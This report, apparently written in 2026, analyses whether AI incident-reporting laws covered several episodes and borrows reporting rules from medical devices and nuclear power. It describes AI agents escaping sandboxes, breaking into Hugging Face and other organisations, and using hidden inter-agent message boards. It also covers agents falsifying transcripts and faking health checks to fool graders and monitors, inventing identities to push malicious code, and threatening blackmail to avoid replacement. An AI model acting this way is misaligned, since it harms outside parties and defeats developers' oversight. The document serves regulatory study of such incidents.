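The evaluation exception is the easiest element. It excludes only conduct in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking of an assigned program. Arnold and Llerena see no sign that the test contemplated an attack on a real company, let alone deception of OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore wrongly states that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The exception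 also appears only in the deception clause, so a death during an evaluation could still be reportable, although Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes every reportable incident as one that happens outside an evaluation.

Deception is harder to classify. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to complete its test with stolen information. They also give the opposing view, that the models used every available means to solve the task and that no public evidence showed them hiding it.

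The July facts raise a further problem because the clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls or monitoring, so the deception has to be the means. OpenAI's July account (OpenAI, 2026) describes models that got past the network controls by exploiting a software flaw, which is closer to breaking in than to deceiving anyone. Handing in a stolen answer might be deceptive, but by then the models would already have been outside. Using other people's credentials is a kind of impersonation, but it deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

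Arnold and Llerena consider the risk element the hardest to satisfy. The statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, but this one came nowhere near the thresholds for deaths or damage. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the possible consequences of its actions, so greater hacking skill alone can't satisfy the element. But OpenAI wrote in July that the incident implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". A regulator could use that statement as evidence that the breach revealed a higher risk than the tests alone had.

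On these facts the breach was probably not reportable, mainly because nothing then public showed deception being used to defeat a control.

California's officials reached the same conclusion. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The quotation does not show which element was missing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

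By then Snow could have known about the message board, which strengthens the case only slightly. The board did subvert a control, because OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another. But an unauthorized channel is not necessarily deceptive, and the agents left their messages in folder names on a shared service, where OpenAI's own responders had come across an earlier board in June.

### What the August reports changed

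The falsified records matter more. A transcript lists each command an agent runs and its result. The agents found a way to interfere with the software that runs commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, or just over 7%. In one, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL" and then waits, but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" and no wait.

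This resembles the hypothetical case of the model that wrote false entries in its log while tidying code, and it is hard to deny that the agents used deceptive techniques. It is less clear whether they used those techniques against OpenAI, whether they were subverting monitoring, and whether their conduct demonstrates enough risk.

**Against the developer.** The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, and this seems to count as deceiving the developer. The clause refers to deceiving "the frontier developer" without requiring that the target be a human employee, and a company that launches tens of thousands of agents has to supervise them through software. If lying to that software didn't count, the clause would cover less and less as companies automated their oversight. OpenAI could still argue, though this seems weaker, that its agents were cheating on a test and not deceiving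 the company, since Wijk and colleagues found that they reasoned only rarely, and weakly, about hiding anything from people.

The finding about the agents' motives is also less certain than it sounds. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search the transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Almost all of their data also comes from 7 to 13 July. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The investigation did not cover this activity, which is where one would expect to see any attempts by agents to hide from OpenAI's staff.

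**Controls or monitoring.** The agents expected the grader to check whether they had followed the rules, which is monitoring in the ordinary sense, though a grader that only measured performance might not count. It should not matter that the grader was imaginary, since the words "to subvert" describe a purpose. The agents also tried to evade real checks. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents often reasoned about getting around automated security measures, including by faking the health checks that OpenAI's infrastructure carries out.

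The agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face support the same conclusion. In July OpenAI described models searching for the test's solutions, which is ordinary cheating. Wijk and colleagues had Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader's code or in access to it, about 60 of them as their main motive, so these agents were looking for a way past a check.

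OpenAI's best reply is that the false entries were trials. All the ones investigators found were small and easy to spot. None hid the attack on Hugging Face or disguised an illegitimately obtained flag, and attempts to alter earlier parts of the transcripts apparently failed. A company could reasonably say that an agent testing a method of deception has not yet used it to subvert anything. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsification.

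**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** The two readings of "demonstrates" give different answers here. If the deception itself must have raised the risk, the event doesn't qualify, because a few test entries concealed nothing dangerous. If the deception only has to reveal a higher risk, the case for qualifying is fairly strong, because developers and outside investigators rely on transcripts to find out what agents did, and these agents learned to falsify them within about a day of setting up the board, then shared the method. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, also called it a major warning shot.

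OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is good evidence that customers face a lower risk, but weaker evidence about the risk inside the laboratory, because neither safeguard was in use for these tests.

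The event was therefore probably reportable if "demonstrates" means "reveals", and probably not if the deception must itself have increased the risk. The first reading fits the word better, so a cautious developer would have filed a report.

The Office of Emergency Services has not adopted this view. It later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but doesn't settle the question, because the clause depends on whether a model deceived its developer, not on whether there was a cybersecurity incident. The office's view is also not final, since the state's Attorney General, who can seek penalties, has announced an investigation of the breach.

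Others accept that the law did not apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's report that the existing disclosure rules did not cover the breach. OpenAI has asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks an earlier bill of his that was vetoed would have covered the breach.

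If the event was reportable, the deadline is uncertain too. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and held the transcripts, which would make a report due by 4 August. But people may not have recognized the false entries until Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices, between 29 July and 16 August. If the 15 days start only when someone recognizes the facts that make an event reportable, the deadline could have been as late as 31 August.

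### The breach under the OECD terms and EU rules

The breach is an AI incident under the OECD's definitions. Hugging Face had to contain an intrusion, investigate it and replace credentials, and the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property.

The result under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act is less clear, because none of its four harms obviously occurred. The best candidate is an infringement of data protection law, if the private data that agents copied included personal data. No report was due under Article 73 in any case, since its rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply and neither model was being used as one.

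The EU's code of practice fits this episode better. Its five-day reporting category explicitly includes cyberattacks, and this attack succeeded. OpenAI identified its models' involvement on 20 July, so a report was due by 25 July. The European Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it.

OpenAI could still have argued that the Act's exemption for testing applied. The argument is strong for the prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. According to OpenAI's technical report, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Sol's share of the attack was small, but the Code's only test is whether the involvement of a company's model led to the breach. OpenAI could answer that it was testing Sol in a configuration it does not sell.

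### Anthropic's three breached organizations

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

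This is an incident under the OECD's definition for the same reason as the Hugging Face breach. It is a cyberattack under the Code, though the testing exemption could matter more here, depending on which of the models were on the market at the time. The deception clause probably does not apply, because a malicious package deceives the people who install it, and they did not work for Anthropic. If the faulty setup left a route to the internet open, the models also did not need to subvert a control to use it.

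### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Between 25 and 28 July, agents that the UK's AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts at a hacking challenge, for which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in 1 of its 35.

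In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

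This episode involves more elaborate deception of real people than any other here, but it clearly falls outside the deception clause, which covers only deception of the frontier developer. The agent was deceiving maintainers and other outsiders. Anthropic was not running the test, and the institute is not a frontier developer. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception does not apply, because nobody designed the challenge for that purpose. Under the OECD's terms, the episode was a near miss and therefore a hazard. Because the attack failed, it is also hard to call it a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

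### OpenAI's model that posted to GitHub

On 20 July, the day before it acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model. The model, built for long tasks, had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, against its instructions. KQED notes that the sandbox's only route to the internet was a service for fetching software packages.

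The clause does not cover the post, because the model disobeyed openly by putting its work on a public website. The escape would count as a deceptive technique if the model disguised what it was doing to get past OpenAI's controls, for example by making a forbidden request look like a permitted one. Whether a report was due would then depend on the risk. If the model found an opening and used it without deception, no report was due. In the OECD's terms the escape is a hazard, because a model that can leave its sandbox could plausibly damage someone else's systems, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

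### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

The June 2026 access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, may be classified differently under the OECD and EU definitions because of where it happened. If an agent opened patients' records, this harmed their privacy, and the OECD would count a breach of the law protecting that privacy as an incident wherever it happened. Point (c) of Article 3(49) is narrower because it requires an infringement of obligations under EU law, and EU data protection law will often not cover Australian patients' records.

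The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches has no such limit, so unauthorized access to a health system could qualify if it was serious. California's deception clause would apply only if the agent hid the access from its own developer.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a fictional scenario in which an engineer was about to replace it, and the model threatened to blackmail him. The tests took place before SB 53 came into force, but they illustrate what the exception is for, because the researchers designed the scenario to test whether the model would behave this way.

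The tests would fail the clause even without the exception, since a threat is not a deceptive technique.

### The verdicts side by side

Several published opinions address whether these laws required a report. California's emergency office said that the Hugging Face breach was below the threshold, Arnold and Llerena called coverage unclear, and Bastians and Herbosch argued that the breach was reportable under the EU AI Act. Mission Local and The Next Web write that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's breaches, but neither checks those breaches against each element of the deception clause. The verdicts below are this report's own, even where they agree with one of these opinions. "Arguable" means that the answer depends on a disputed reading or on a fact given in the cell. The Article 3(49) column shows only whether one of that article's four harms occurred.

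| Episode | OECD terms | Article 3(49) | EU Code | Deception clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, on the July facts | Yes, incident: it cost an outside company money | Arguable: only if the copied data included personal data | Yes: a successful cyberattack | No: the models forced their way past controls, with no known deception |
| Hugging Face, after 26 August | Yes, incident: same reason | Arguable: same condition | Yes: a model already on sale took part | Arguable: agents falsified records, but the risk element is disputed |
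| Anthropic's three organizations | Yes, incident: models broke into outside systems | Arguable: only if data or property suffered a listed harm | Arguable: a cyberattack, but the testing exemption may apply | No: the deception was aimed at outsiders |
| UK institute's tests | Yes, hazard: a maintainer stopped the attack | No: no listed harm followed | No: the attack failed | No: the agent deceived outsiders, not its developer |
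| OpenAI's GitHub post | Yes, hazard: an escaped model could damage other systems | No: a public post is not a listed harm | Arguable: the escape was a breach, but perhaps not a serious one | Arguable: only if the model disguised its escape and the risk was high enough |
| Medicare portal | Arguable: an incident if an agent opened records, otherwise a hazard at most | Arguable: only if EU law protected the records | Arguable: only if the breach was serious | No: access to records does not deceive the developer |
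| Blackmail tests | Arguable: a hazard if the tendency could plausibly appear in real use | No: the victim was fictional | No: nothing happened outside the test | No: a threat in a test designed to elicit it |

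## Borrowing the medical device rule for harmless malfunctions

In the UK institute's tests, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public project and a maintainer stopped it. None of the AI rules examined so far clearly required a report, because no harm followed and the agent had not deceived its own developer. But under US medical device law (21 CFR Part 803), a manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

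### What a manufacturer must report

*If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), gives the rule in force in June 2026. A manufacturer must report when it has information that reasonably suggests that a device it markets may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report when a device has malfunctioned and that device or a similar one would be "likely to cause or contribute to" such harm if the malfunction recurred. This second condition, the recurrence test, resembles a behavior trigger because it starts from what the device did, but its severity threshold depends on a forecast of harm.

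The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the terms in non-binding guidance, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016). A malfunction is the "failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim in the device's labeling. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does more than trivial permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent such damage.

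The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report, counted from the day after any of its employees becomes aware of the information, so a complaint to a sales representative is enough to start the period. The deadline is five working days if the event calls for remedial action, such as a recall, to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. That period starts only when a technical manager or someone who handles such reports becomes aware of the need for action, because the FDA doesn't expect other staff to recognize it. The FDA can also make a written request for five-day reports.

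### When the FDA presumes danger

The recurrence test does not ask how likely the malfunction is to happen again. The FDA presumes that it will, and the manufacturer considers only what would follow. According to the guidance, a malfunction is reportable if any of these is true:

- The chance that a recurrence would cause death or serious injury is "not remote".
- The malfunction affects the device catastrophically, in a way that may lead to death or serious injury.
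- The device can no longer perform its essential function, and this could cause death or serious injury.
- The device is a long-term implant or keeps the patient alive.
- The manufacturer takes remedial action under certain parts of the device statute, or would have to.

The FDA adds that an implant's malfunction does not qualify automatically and must still meet the recurrence test.

Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it remains dangerous. The presumption lasts until two years pass without another such harm, or until the manufacturer has valid data showing that the likelihood of another is remote. A manufacturer needs an exemption to stop reporting before the two years end.

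The regulation's "likely" and the guidance's "not remote" may not be the same standard. A 3% chance of death is not likely in ordinary English, but few doctors would call it remote. The FDA's guidance covers many more events, and an AI law that copied only the regulation's wording would omit this broader standard.

### A dosing error, from failure to decision

Suppose the hospital's dosing software is a medical device on the US market. On Monday 1 February 2027 it recommends ten times the right dose of a heart drug, and a pharmacist catches the error before anyone gives the patient that dose. The hospital does not have to report a malfunction, but the pharmacist complains to the manufacturer's sales representative that afternoon.

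The software's labeling promises a correct dose, so the error counts as a malfunction. The manufacturer confirms that the patient was not harmed, then assumes the software will make the same error again. A tenfold overdose of this drug could stop a patient's heart, so the chance of a death is not remote.

The malfunction may still be reportable even though the pharmacist caught it. The FDA discusses a case in which a user intervenes in time, and it still applies the recurrence test. It doesn't specify how much weight to give the chance that someone would intervene again, but if manufacturers could always assume that someone would, few malfunctions of this kind would be reportable.

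The report is due by 3 March. If the head of engineering concludes on 8 February that every hospital must stop using the software to prevent deaths, the report is due by 16 February, since the 15th is a federal holiday.

Small changes to the facts can change the result:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A nurse typed the wrong weight, and the software worked properly | No report, but the manufacturer keeps a record |
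| The software printed the right dose in the wrong font | No report, unless the font could lead someone to misread the dose |
| A technician fixed the error during routine servicing | Still reportable |
| The patient received the dose and died | Reportable as a death |

### How many reports the rule produces

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page. The trade publication MedTech Dive says most of them concern malfunctions. In a large sample from September 2019 to December 2022, 65% of the reports were for malfunctions and 0.3% were for deaths.

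The FDA has responded by letting manufacturers combine some malfunction reports. It tested quarterly summaries in 2015 (Al-Faruque, 2022, *FDA aims to clarify device malfunction summary reporting requirements*) and set up a permanent voluntary program in August 2018. The program covers certain devices in the two lower of the FDA's three risk classes. The FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting (VMSR) Program for Manufacturers* (2024) explains how it works. According to an FDA bulletin, manufacturers may still have to report some malfunctions individually. One of the program's main principles is that the public should be able to see the information whether it is reported individually or in a summary.

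The FDA decides eligibility for summary reporting by product code, a label for a type of device. This works because a device such as an infusion pump does one job and tends to fail in familiar ways. A language model that writes code, screens applicants and tests network security has no equivalent label, so an AI authority would have to sort reports by type of behavior. For example, it could accept a quarterly count of cases in which coding agents delete failing tests, but require a separate report the first time an agent falsifies its log.

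### Late and misfiled reports

The best evidence on lateness comes from a study in the medical journal The BMJ. Researchers compared when manufacturers said they learned of each event with when the FDA received the report. Of the 4,432,548 manufacturer reports studied, 71% arrived within 30 days, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025).

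BMJ Group's announcement puts the number that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million, but this is too high. That total includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. The reports known to be late number about 600,000, or 13.5%, and two-thirds of those took more than 180 days. The announcement's figures also allow a comparison by type of event:

| Event | Reports | Known to be late | Share late |
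|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 13% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14% |

Manufacturers were about as slow to report malfunctions as injuries, so the forecast required by the recurrence test does not seem to add much delay. A few companies' habits may be the bigger problem, since three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. An AI reporting rule would cover far fewer companies, so one with poor procedures could distort most of what an authority knows. The researchers could not determine why reports were late, and they relied on dates that the manufacturers supplied.

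Reports can also be filed in the wrong category. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) describes a search of reports from 1991 to 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". Researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 of the reports that manufacturers and others had not filed as deaths. They estimated that about 31,500 such reports involved a death, or 17% of all the deaths they identified. The FDA routinely reviews every report marked as a death but, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, lacks the capacity to review most others. A malfunction report may therefore go unread, even though the rule is meant to give early warning.

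Both studies start from reports that the FDA received, so neither can show how often a manufacturer files nothing because it decides that a harmless malfunction would be harmless if it recurred. An AI developer would make that decision more often than any other.

### A literal translation for AI

With as few changes as possible, the rule would read:

> A developer must report any failure of a model it markets within 30 days of becoming aware of the failure, if a recurrence in that model or a similar one would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A model fails when it does not meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended.

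The Hugging Face breach exposes several weaknesses in this version. The clause covers only marketed models, but most of the agents ran on an unreleased prototype. Devices in clinical trials fall under separate FDA rules with their own reporting duties. OpenAI would still have had to consider the breach, because GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale and took part.

The agents did not perform as intended, since OpenAI wanted them to attack an assigned program and they attacked Hugging Face. It is harder to determine whether a recurrence would be likely to kill or injure someone. The attack cost the company money and exposed private code, and a similar attack on a similar company would probably do the same and injure nobody. The breach was therefore not reportable under the ordinary meaning of "likely". It might have been reportable under the FDA's "not remote" standard, because the agents chose their own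 target and could have chosen one whose failure endangers patients.

### Which specification a model could fail

A medical device has a specification for nearly everything it is supposed to do. But developers train general-purpose models to handle requests that nobody has listed in advance, so there may be no written standard for how a model should behave in a given case. For example, no product specification covers what an agent should do when it gets stuck on an impossible hacking task.

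The definition's other half, "otherwise perform as intended", partly fills this gap, but it lets developers decide afterwards what they intended. If an agent finishes a job by finding an unexpected way around a security control, the developer could call that resourceful rather than a malfunction.

Published documents would provide the authority with a fixed standard for judging the conduct. The closest equivalent to a device's labeling is a model specification, which describes how a developer wants its models to behave. A rule against deceiving the people who supervise the model, for example, would cover the falsified log. Specifications are often broad, so models would constantly breach them in trivial ways, but the recurrence test could filter out most of those breaches.

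A safety framework suits this purpose less well. It mostly describes what the company will do, such as which dangers it will test for and when it will add safeguards, so a model cannot easily violate it. It is more useful for identifying the safeguards the company relies on. If the company promises in its framework that monitoring will catch an agent that attacks outside systems, an agent that evades the monitoring contradicts that published claim.

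The developer writes both documents, so it could avoid reports by promising less. Device manufacturers also write their own labeling, but many need FDA clearance or approval before they can sell, and few buyers would choose a pump with no stated accuracy. AI developers face less of this pressure, since customers rarely choose a model for its promises about logs. Published documents should therefore supplement, not replace, the ordinary test of what the developer told the model to do.

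### Estimating the harm from a recurrence

The manufacturer of the dosing software knows that a recurrence would mean the same drug, ten times too strong. Misaligned behavior is less predictable. The next agent that tries to find out how a grader works might attack a hospital, or it might read a public manual. Whether a recurrence seems dangerous therefore depends on how the developer describes the failure. "An agent copied code from Hugging Face" and "agents attacked whichever outside system seemed useful" are both accurate, but only the first sounds tolerable if repeated.

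The number of recurrences matters as well. The FDA's guidance refers to the consequences of "a recurrence", in the singular. Suppose a type of misbehavior has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm each time it occurs, which a developer could reasonably call remote. If copies of the model repeat it 50,000 times in a year, the chance of at least one serious harm is over 99% (1 − 0.9999^50,000). An AI clause has to specify whether it means the probability per occurrence or the probability across all occurrences.

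The FDA's shortcuts would be of limited help for AI. The presumption after a death would rarely apply, because few deaths have a known link to misaligned behavior. Two years without incident would mean little for a model that its developer replaces after six months, or for one that conceals what it does. The FDA also lets a manufacturer rely on a qualified person, such as a physician or biomedical engineer, to conclude that a recurrence would not be dangerous, but AI has no profession with comparable training and data for that judgment.

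Using remedial action as a trigger for reporting is the shortcut that transfers best. A developer that pauses a model because of its conduct, as OpenAI did with the model that posted to GitHub, has already decided that a repeat would be serious, so nobody has to estimate a probability. The FDA's version also covers a company that should have acted but did not, which makes developers less tempted to leave a model running to avoid a report.

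Reports about software that is itself a medical device are too few to resolve these difficulties. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* finds only 215 reports under software product codes among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019, though those codes do not capture every software failure. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* links 943 reports to 823 devices over 14 years. The numbers could be low because the software rarely fails, or because manufacturers do not recognize its failures as malfunctions.

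### A revised recurrence clause

A version that deals with these problems could read:

> A developer must report an event within 15 days after any employee becomes aware of information that reasonably suggests that:
>
> (a) a model acted against its instructions, the developer's published account of how its models should behave, or a safeguard the developer relies on; and
>
> (b) the developer paused or restricted the model because of this conduct, or there is more than a remote chance that the same kind of conduct would cause serious harm within a year, across all settings where the developer runs or offers that model or a similar one.
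>
> The developer must assume that the conduct will recur. It may count on a safeguard to prevent harm only if it can show that the safeguard would work.

Serious harm would need its own definition. If it includes serious damage to other people's computer systems as well as death and injury, the Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies. OpenAI would have to report it even after repairing the sandbox, just as a manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even after a technician has fixed it.

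The clause might also have produced an earlier report. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission during training. That agent had crossed a safeguard, and there was arguably more than a remote chance that others would cause harm the same way. If so, a report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face locked the agents out. But the team would have had to make that judgment, and OpenAI's staff let a related run continue in June.

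SB 53 leaves open whether the developer of the model that falsified its log while tidying code must consider what other copies of the model could do if they falsified their logs too. The words "all the settings" would require the developer to do so.

Those words are also the clause's main weakness. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test in a hobby project does no damage, but the same assistant may also write software for hospitals, where a deleted test could hide a fatal error. A strict reading of the clause would require a separate report for each deletion. The clause would be workable only if the authority, like the FDA, accepted periodic summaries for conduct it already understood.

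## Borrowing reportable conditions and precursor analysis from nuclear power

The recurrence test requires a company to forecast what would happen if a harmless failure recurred. US nuclear law leaves most of that forecast to the regulator. A reactor operator reports that a safety system was not working, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then calculates how close the plant came to an accident. An AI authority could adopt the reporting requirement now, but nobody has the data needed to do the calculation for AI.

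### What a reactor operator must report

Two regulations set the duty. 10 CFR 50.72 requires a call to the NRC within hours, and 10 CFR 50.73 requires a written report. The deadlines for the call, in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* as of July 2026, depend on the event:

| Latest notice | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency, or departs from the plant's license limits under the rule that permits this |
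| 4 hours | The operator starts a shutdown that the license limits require, or the protection system shuts down a running reactor unexpectedly |
| 8 hours | The plant or its main safety barriers are seriously degraded, or a fault could have prevented a safety function |

Both eight-hour examples are conditions that must be reported even if no accident occurs. A reactor's main barriers are the metal tubes around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. The second example covers anything that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of systems needed to shut down the reactor, remove leftover heat, control radioactive releases or limit an accident. If a mechanic finds that the emergency cooling pumps would not have started, the operator must report it even though nobody had needed the pumps.

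eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days of discovery and covers events up to three years old. The duty to call about a lost safety function applies only if the problem still existed "at the time of discovery". The rule for written reports omits those words, so an operator that learns of a fault it has already repaired doesn't have to call but must still write the report.

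The report must state the cause of each failure (if known), how the operator discovered it, and which other equipment could have done the same job. These events can be undramatic. In 2024, according to an entry in NRC's *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*, the South Texas Project reported that two of its essential chilled water trains (parallel sets of safety equipment) were not working.

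Under the safety-function rule, operators do not have to report a single failed component if a backup in the same system was available. But they must report a single cause that disables two independent trains in a safety system, or one train in each of several systems. A related rule covers a single cause that could have prevented a safety function in different systems, except for normal wear and dependencies expected from the approved design. These exceptions affect workload, and NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) records an objection that reporting every degraded component would be too burdensome.

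These rules may soon change. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to end immediate notification of nonemergency events. NRC staff warned that dropping some of these notifications could "unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events. In NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), they nevertheless proposed eliminating some of the criteria.

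In September 2026, the NRC included an update to nonemergency reporting in a wider proposed overhaul (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The final rule was due on 31 March 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Anyone copying the current text should check after that date whether it has changed.

### How the NRC calculates how close a plant came

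Training material from the NRC lists "identifying precursors of more significant events" among the uses of these reports. A precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to a serious accident. The agency's Accident Sequence Precursor program, which began in 1979, looks for them in four steps:

1. Analysts screen the reports and set aside events that could not have brought the plant much closer to core damage, the overheating and melting of its fuel.
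2. They map each remaining event onto a risk model of that plant. The model lays out the combinations of failures that lead to core damage and gives each failure a probability.
3. They set the probability of whatever failed to 1, leave the other equipment at its usual failure rates, and run the model.
4. They compare the result with two thresholds. An event is a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

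The result for an event, such as a power cut, is the conditional probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong. The result for a condition, such as a pump found broken, is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the pump was out of service, up to a year.

In recent years, the program has typically found about five to fifteen precursors a year out of a few hundred written reports. Its annual reports through the early 2020s list no significant precursor after 2002. The closest event was in August 2020, when a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid. The NRC estimated the probability of core damage at about 8 in 10,000.

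### A worked example

Suppose a plant loses grid power. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails 3% of the time. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core for several hours, and the pump fails 5% of the time. The chance that workers do not restore power in those hours is 10%. (These numbers are invented, and a real model has thousands of parts.) If all of these fail, the core is damaged. If the failures are independent, the conditional probability is the product of the remaining barriers' failure probabilities:

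| State of the plant when the grid fails | Calculation | Core damage, per million | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else works normally | 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 4.5 | Precursor |
| One diesel is already broken | 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 150 | Precursor |
| One diesel and the steam pump are broken | 0.03 × 0.1 | 3,000 | Significant precursor |
| One diesel is broken, and the other has a 30% chance of sharing its fault | 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 1,500 | Significant precursor |

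In the last row only one machine has failed, but the result is ten times higher than in the second row because the two diesels are no longer independent.

How long a fault goes unnoticed also matters. Suppose one diesel is broken for 30 days while the grid stays up. If the grid fails 0.03 times a year on average, the increase in probability is 0.03 × 30/365 × (150 − 4.5) per million, or about 0.4 in a million, which is below the threshold. If nobody notices the broken diesel for 120 days, the increase is about 1.4 in a million, which makes the same fault a precursor.

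### Davis-Besse in 1977 and Three Mile Island in 1979

The history of US reactors includes a precursor that somebody reported and a later accident that followed the same path.

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, so the system kept losing water. The operators misread a rising water level in one tank as a sign that the system had plenty of water, and they cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they realized what was wrong and closed a second valve. The reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power, and the core was not damaged.

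The plant's owner reported the event, and both the NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated it. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, wrote a memo warning that the same sequence at full power could uncover the core. He recommended telling operators not to cut back the emergency water too soon, but the recommendation stalled inside the company and had not reached the plants by March 1979.

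On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, which was running at nearly full power. A control-room light showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. They made the same mistake about the water level and cut back the emergency supply. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

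The 1977 report gave the regulator and the manufacturer the facts, and an engineer worked out the right lesson from them, but the lesson did not reach the people who would need it. At the time, no one routinely calculated how close such an event had come to core damage. The precursor program later analyzed the 1977 event and found it well above the threshold for a significant precursor.

The NRC tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. Its *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* required plants to report such events promptly by telephone from 1980. Its *Licensee Event Report System* (1983) set up a system of written reports to replace the separate reporting requirements in individual plants' licenses. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, partly to share lessons between plants.

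The state AI laws are weak on sharing lessons between companies, since California and New York publish only anonymized summaries of developers' reports. If one company reported that a model had learned to falsify its log, those laws would not require the authority to warn another company whose monitoring had the same flaw. A drafter who borrows the nuclear rule should add a duty to circulate the lesson promptly, without the reporting company's name if necessary.

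### Davis-Besse in 2002

A rule that requires plants to report conditions also works only if someone inspects for them. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. In places, only a stainless steel lining, at most about a centimetre thick and not designed to contain pressure, still held back the high-pressure water.

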